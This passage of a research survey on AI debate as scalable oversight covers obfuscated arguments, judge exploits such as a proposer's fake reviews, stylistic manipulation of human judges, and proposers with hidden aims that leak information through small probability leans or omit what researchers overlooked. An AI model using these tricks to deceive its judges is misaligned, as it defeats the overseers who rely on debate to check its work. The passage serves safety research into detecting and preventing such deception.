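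Even so, the experiments put enough pressure on the debaters to produce judge exploits, such as the Gemini proposer's fake reviews. Arcadia Alignment saw exploits on programming questions just from keeping the best of ten solutions, and takes this as a sign that best-of-N applies enough pressure to study effects that would appear in reinforcement learning. If obfuscated arguments were as common in the starting model as these exploits and earned as much reward, some would probably have appeared, so their absence is some evidence that they are rarer or less rewarding.

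Best-of-ten sampling provides much less evidence about very rare strategies. Keeping the best of ten samples moves a model away from its starting policy by a KL divergence of at most log 10 − 9/10, or about 1.4. To always use an argument that the starting model produces once in a million attempts, the model would have to move by log(10⁶), or about 13.8.

### What an untrained critic adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured what a critic contributes before training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree with it. For comparison, the same judge heard the proposer defend its solution without a critic.

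The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying wrong ones. This prevents a judge from doing well by always giving the same verdict. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
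| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +0.157 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +0.140 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.002 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less after the critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers call this explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

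A later update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on competition maths, and debate now helped in five of eight pairings. One of the new successes depends on what debate is compared with. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after the proposer had argued for its solution at length, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. In that case, the critic seems mainly to have undone the harm done by the proposer's argument.

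The failures aren't evidence of obfuscation, which can defeat even a critic that knows the answer is wrong. In the failed programming pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Some of the weaker judges also made basic arithmetic mistakes when checking claims. Nobody had trained the proposers to win, so their wrong solutions were probably ordinary mistakes.

The successes aren't evidence against obfuscation either, since the proposers had no practice at hiding flaws. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2024 self-play experiment with Arnesen, commented that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an elaborate way of marking answers. He wanted tests in which the debaters oppose each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They don't know how training would change the debaters, and plan to study this and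 to deliberately cause failures in debate protocols.

They also suspect that their judges often just adopted the critic's opinion. The larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the questions the critic got wrong were probably harder. Such a judge could resist obfuscation by trusting a reliable critic, since it would reject any answer the critic called wrong without knowing where the flaw was. Once training also rewards the critic for attacking correct answers, the judge can no longer rely on the critic's opinion, and the critic has to point to the flaw.

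### Signs that would identify obfuscation

A better experiment could check the false answers that a judge accepts for four signs of obfuscation: the critic identifies the answer as wrong, it can't locate the flaw, it does better with more computation, and the argument contains no surface trick. Each sign alone has other explanations, so researchers would have to measure all four on the same arguments.

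They could begin by freezing a trained proposer, collecting its solutions to problems with known answers, and asking the critic, outside the debate, how likely each solution is to be correct. The set should include correct solutions, because otherwise a critic that rejects everything would appear accurate. Kenton and colleagues have done something similar by training their critic to classify solutions. The test would continue with the false answers that the judge accepted and the critic confidently rejected.

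Next, the critic would make many attempts to name a faulty step in each solution, and the experimenters need a reliable way to grade these attempts. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers datasets of flawed solutions in which experts have marked the errors. But its expert comparisons showed that an error's location can be ambiguous even to someone who has both the correct answer and the flawed one. It would be fairer to accept any step that really is wrong than only the one an expert marked. The datasets would be most useful for screening critics, because their errors are ordinary mistakes that no model was trained to hide, and a critic that can't find those is too weak for this test.

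The experimenters would then repeat the search with larger budgets. If an argument has one flaw among 1,024 steps and the critic can only check steps at random, it finds the flaw 1% of the time with 10 checks, 10% with 100 and 98% with 1,000. A careless mistake would turn up almost immediately. Barnes similarly said in the 2025 discussion that what matters is how fast exploring the argument produces evidence about which debater is dishonest. If the critic never finds the flaw on any budget, the result is ambiguous, because the argument may be enormous or the critic may not understand the subject.

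To check whether surface tricks misled the judge, another model could rewrite the debate in plain prose, keeping every claim about the problem but removing emphasis, padding and fake reviews. If the judge now rejects the answer, the style probably misled it. If it still accepts the answer, the experimenters could show it the flaw. If it then rejects the answer, it had been missing information that the critic couldn't supply. Otherwise, it either resists correction or is too weak to follow it.

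| Why the judge accepted a false answer | Critic knows it is false | Critic finds the flaw on a normal budget | Critic finds it on a larger budget | What corrects the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic lacks the knowledge | No | Rarely | Perhaps | Being shown the flaw |
| Proposer used a surface trick | Usually | Usually | Usually | Removing the trick |
| Judge is stubborn or weak | Usually | Usually | Usually | A better judge |
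| Argument is obfuscated | Yes | Rarely | More often | Being shown the flaw |

The test could also show why the Gemini critic struggled to convince the judge. If the critic could identify a faulty step only with a much larger budget, obfuscation would be a better explanation than a judge that was hard to persuade.

### Checking the test on known cases

Before relying on a negative result, researchers should check that the test can detect obfuscation they have planted. They could multiply two secret primes and have a proposer argue that the product has no factors, using claims about ranges of numbers as in the RSA-2048 example. The experimenters would know which claim was false, and could choose longer primes to make the flaw harder to find. If the test missed these arguments, its failure to find others would be very weak evidence that there were none.

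Obfuscated arguments about prime factors are unusually easy to recognise, so the experimenters should also plant some in ordinary English. They could instruct a model to follow Barnes and Christiano's recipe on physics questions and have experts record where each argument fails. Comparing the rewards for these arguments with those for honest ones would show whether the rules favour obfuscation. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how strongly a method of supervision favours truth-telling over deception. They argue that earlier debate experiments don't generalise to other methods.

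Even if planted obfuscation earns a high reward, training may never produce it. Researchers could check this by running the test on versions of the proposer saved before, during and after training. An untrained model will sometimes make an honest mistake that nobody can locate, so the measurement before training provides a baseline. A rise above it would suggest that training was favouring arguments with flaws that nobody can locate. The same critics should examine every version, since a change in the critic could otherwise look like a change in the proposer.

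How much a negative result can rule out depends on the number of arguments examined. If researchers examine 3,000 accepted false answers and find no obfuscation, they can be 95% confident that obfuscation accounts for less than about 0.1% of such answers, assuming the test rarely misses it. Making 100 attempts to locate each flaw would take 300,000 model calls, or roughly $3,000 at Arcadia Alignment's average cost of about one cent per call. The larger search budgets would cost more.

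Finding suitable questions may be harder than paying for the calls. The questions have to be difficult enough for a flaw to stay hidden, yet the experimenters must be sure of the answers. Elasky and colleagues struggled to meet both requirements when choosing datasets for their much simpler experiment. They abandoned three sets of programming and maths problems because too many answers were marked wrongly, and found that their models had already mastered four other sets.

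## Where the worst-case assumption overstates and understates the risk

Even if a thorough test found no obfuscated arguments, debate could still fail in other ways. The theorems assume a more dangerous proposer than training is likely to produce, but also a better judge and a better-informed critic than developers may have.

| Assumption in the theorems | What may be true of trained debaters | Effect on the estimated risk |
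|---|---|---|
| The proposer may use any strategy within its computing budget | It uses strategies that it tried and that earned reward | Overstated |
| A failure on any question counts | Many failures are rare and correctable | Overstated, except for irreversible decisions |
| The judge is right about every simple claim | The judge has biases that debaters can learn | Understated |
| The critic knows what the proposer knows | The proposer may have private information | Understated |
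| Only the verdict matters | The choice of true claims can also have effects | Understated |

### A proposer that can use any strategy

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for every strategy in a given set, which could contain all language models of a certain size and design, including those with weights that no training run would reach. Li and colleagues treat each question separately, so their proposer may use a different trick on each one.

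A trained model has to answer all questions with the same weights. Suppose an obfuscation trick works on one question in 10,000, and the model tries it on 1% of those. In a million debates, the model will meet about 100 suitable questions and use the trick about once. In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, every trick that took hold had first been rewarded at least 234 times.

The theorems therefore overstate the risk from narrow tricks. They overstate the risk less for a general method such as Barnes and Christiano's recipe, which could earn reward on many questions, and the same may be true for a model that can plan during a debate. Such a model might work out an obfuscated argument for the question being debated, as the human debaters did, even if training had never rewarded that argument.

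### When rare failures matter

A worst-case guarantee fails if a false answer reliably wins on even one question. Whether that failure matters in practice depends on what people do with the answers.

Buhl and colleagues describe a setting in which rare failures do little damage. A research agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Nobody can predict which errors the judge will miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume every error does as much harm as possible and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research.

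Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. If sabotage takes at least five bad actions, about 0.4% of runs will contain enough. If one bad action is enough, about 63% of runs will.

The failures also have to be correctable. In this safety case, developers keep training the agent on debates about its actions, and the harm it can do before the next update has to be small compared with what is at stake. The runs must be isolated too, so that errors in different runs can't add up to one act of sabotage.

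Suppose a company relies on one debated report to decide whether to release a powerful AI system, and the release cannot be reversed. If debate fails by accident once in 1,000 reports, the chance that it fails on this one is about one in 1,000. But a system that lied only in this report would have the same low error rate. The worst-case assumption is reasonable here if the system might recognise the important question and have a reason to lie about it, but too pessimistic if the errors are ordinary mistakes.

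Buhl and colleagues say their argument doesn't extend to such decisions. They find it plausible that people are less likely to miss severe errors than minor ones, in which case the remaining errors might not matter much, but they are far from confident of this.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training against human reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. AI researchers that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, and ten that agree because of a shared blind spot provide little more evidence than one. Many individually minor results could then support a badly overconfident conclusion that a system is safe. The paper adds that debate may not solve this, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

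### A judge with a systematic bias

In the theorems, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that the debaters can consult and that counts as correct on every simple claim. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people systematically rated positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable.

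For example, suppose a treatment is harmful, but the judge would accept "the treatment is safe" 80% of the time and "the treatment causes harm" only 10% of the time. A critic who truthfully gives the claim of harm a probability of 100% loses 0.9 points on average when the judge rules on it. (These figures leave out the different weights that the protocol gives to different rounds.)

The critic could try to predict the judge instead. For example, it might give "the treatment is safe" 80%, and the proposer might say this is too low, making the next claim "the treatment causes harm". If the critic predicts the judge again and gives this claim 10%, it implies that the treatment is 90% likely to be safe and loses 0.1 points for inconsistency. If it stays consistent and gives 20%, it loses 0.1 points on average because the judge accepts the claim only 10% of the time. Steiner concluded that the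 proposer can always make the critic lose points in one of these two ways. The proposer doesn't need an obfuscated argument, since everyone except the judge can see which claim is false.

Irving answered by separating two questions about safety. Debate is a shortcut for a much larger computation in which the judge would rule on every branch of the argument. The first question is whether that full computation would give safe answers, even if it were changed slightly. The second is whether training debaters produces something close to that computation.

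Obfuscation is a problem because debate takes a shortcut, examining only some of an argument's leaves. If one leaf among 1,024 is false, a debate probably won't reach it, though a judge who examined every leaf would find it. A biased judge could examine them all and still approve the false one, so Irving accepted that systematic bias can ruin the result before the question about training arises. For example, many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise safety research done by AI. Irving remarked that people enjoy being hopeful about new safety schemes, which could bias their judgments of that research.

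Random errors are much less serious. If a judge picks the wrong side at random in 20% of debates, the correct side still wins 80% of them, and training still favours it. Repeating the debate also reduces random errors, and Buhl and colleagues suggest using a paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate independently misses a false paper 10% of the time, three debates will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the judge is biased towards the paper's conclusion, all three may miss it for the same reason.

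### Allowing for some of the judge's errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a judge who is wrong on a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which. It proposes letting the critic overrule the judge on up to that share. The critic has to settle in advance how it will choose the questions, so it can't overrule every verdict that goes against it. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, no matter which questions they affected.

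A judge's error rate is hard to define because it depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong on one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask, but debaters choose which claims reach the judge. They could learn to steer debates toward the kind of claim on which the judge is usually wrong. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make debate safe.

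The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate without known answers to compare against. Irving replied that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by paying for larger teams, more expertise and more time. They can also see which claims trained debaters send to the judge, so they could have experts check a sample. Failing that, they could raise the allowance for errors until debate stopped being useful, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", because it sets the allowance by what keeps debate useful rather than by what is safe.

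Another objection in the discussion is that only a tiny fraction of all possible claims may be relevant to any one question. A dishonest critic could then overrule the judge on every claim that supports a true answer without exceeding its allowance.

### How easily style moves human judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether the style of an argument changes people's verdicts. They wrote 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first. Both sides still had to keep to the facts of the story. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for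 naming the culprit.

On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Each technique had a similar effect, between about 7 and 11 points, but no single effect was statistically significant.

This gives debaters a reason to learn such techniques whether or not their side is right. The experiment doesn't show how well a good opponent could counter them, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the rewritten version. They also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, and most attempts at manipulation may work less well. The participants also had to solve a whole mystery, whereas the theorems assume a ruling on a single simple claim.

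People can also correct their mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that weaker AI judges don't do this, which is worrying because the 2026 training experiments used AI judges. The paper also cites work suggesting that a diverse jury could reduce the effect of systematic errors. If five judges are each wrong 20% of the time independently, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, but adding judges doesn't correct a bias they all share.

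### Whether two copies know the same things

Prover-estimator debate also needs what Irving calls a "B knows what A knows" condition, where A is the proposer and B the critic. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof, the critic can query the proposer's strategy at every step of its own computation. Real critics can do this only if developers give them that access.

Using the same model for both roles helps satisfy the condition, especially if the critic can read the proposer's reasoning. If the two copies share weights throughout training, anything the proposer learns changes the critic too.

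But two copies can have the same abilities and different information. Suppose the proposer picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives the critic only the product. The proposer knows the factors, but the critic would have to find them, which an identical model might be unable to do. If the proposer then argued that the product is prime, it would know exactly which claim was false and could keep the debate away from it. Showing the critic the proposer's notes would solve this if the notes are complete.

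Something similar could happen in ordinary subjects. A proposer may notice a weakness while reasoning at length about a design and leave it out of its answer, while the critic sees only the finished design. In their misleading prompt, Kenton and colleagues asked the proposer for a hidden plan of this kind, but it was bad at this. If developers gave the critic access to such plans, training might also teach the proposer to stop writing them down.

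When the proposer and critic are separate models, as Guan and Hou's were, one can also learn something the other doesn't. Sharing weights avoids this, but the critic may then get worse at noticing fabrications as the proposer learns to persuade. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor got worse in this way.

Finally, the copies may have the same knowledge and make the same mistake, in which case the critic will have no reason to challenge it. The theorem helps little with these questions, because its guarantee that an honest proposer can win applies only when the proposer can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument.

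Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't need equal knowledge, as long as the proposer's arguments are stable. For other protocols, developers could test the need for equal knowledge by planting a flaw, telling only the proposer where it is, and measuring how much more often the proposer wins than when neither side knows.

### True claims chosen for another purpose

A debater might also cause trouble without saying anything false. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a proposer that wants to win but also has a second aim. In their example, the proposer correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It could prove this in several ways, but it picks evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the maintenance, a question the judge was never asked to decide.

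A mathematical study of this uses a version of the 2023 protocol in which the proposer gives a probability for each step of a long argument and the critic may object to any figure that is too far off. The critic has to allow small errors, because nobody can estimate these probabilities exactly. The proposer can use this leeway to shift its probabilities slightly up or down, depending on some fact outside the question.

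A large lean reveals a lot at each step, but the critic will probably catch it and the proposer will lose. A small lean hardly changes the proposer's chance of winning, and what it reveals adds up over the debate. Holland and colleagues show that the total information revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the lean, until there is nothing left to reveal. A proposer that leans half as much therefore needs about four times as many steps to reveal the same amount.

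One toss can't show whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time, but a guess based on the number of heads in 10,000 tosses will be right about 98% of the time. Similarly, each probability in the debate can be acceptable even though the whole series conveys something nobody asked for.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the critic object to a series of small errors in the same direction. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable by checking a single step. The judge has to do more work, and the fix applies only to this kind of bias.

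None of this shows that trained debaters would have a second aim. Holland and colleagues assumed one and didn't train any models. Rewarding a proposer for winning wouldn't obviously give it a second aim, but it also wouldn't remove one the model already had, as long as pursuing that aim didn't make it lose debates.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) described the wider problem a year earlier. Its example is an AI adviser that suggests sound experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. Each answer could pass a debate, so the measured error rate might be zero while the harm accumulates. The distinction between rare and frequent failures is less useful here because no single answer counts as a failure.

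A commenter objected that such an omission makes the answer worse, and that a critic could point it out if the judge would recognise the problem. Debate would then give the adviser a reason to include the missing information. The commenter thought the harder cases were those where people can't recognise the harm even after a full explanation.

Pfau and Irving propose a game that would push an AI system to vary its choices among good answers, so that it couldn't consistently favour those that serve a hidden aim. One commenter feared that the game might lead a harmless system to choose harmful answers about half the time. Pfau and Irving say they don't know how well the game would work with realistic limits on computing power.

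### What a worst-case guarantee would cover

If trained proposers are weaker than the adversary in the theorems, a guarantee against that adversary covers them too. Developers wouldn't have to predict which strategies training will find, or measure whether obfuscation is rare enough to ignore. But they would lose true answers that have no stable argument.

The guarantee holds even if the proposer plays badly, but it requires a good enough critic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a critic exists, but developers still have to train one. If the critic plays badly, it may let false answers through.

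Li and colleagues' protocol should depend less on successful training. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and they expect this to make training more stable. The critic can also use an efficient procedure to choose which subclaim to challenge, so developers might be able to program that choice directly.

A guarantee could also help developers notice that training has failed. In prover-estimator debate, an honest proposer that knows the answers and has stable arguments can earn an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how sensitive the arguments are to small errors. With three levels and ρ = 4, this is 1/256. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a payoff below the expected threshold would show that the proposer lacked stable arguments. A high payoff is harder to interpret, because a weak critic or a biased judge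 could also produce one for false answers. Developers would have to test the critic and the judge separately before relying on a high payoff.

Protocol designers would also have to deal separately with hidden aims and mistakes that both debaters share. Most of the tricks debaters learned in the 2026 experiments worked because the judge accepted something it shouldn't have. A protocol that removed every advantage of obfuscation could still reward those tricks if it kept the same judge.
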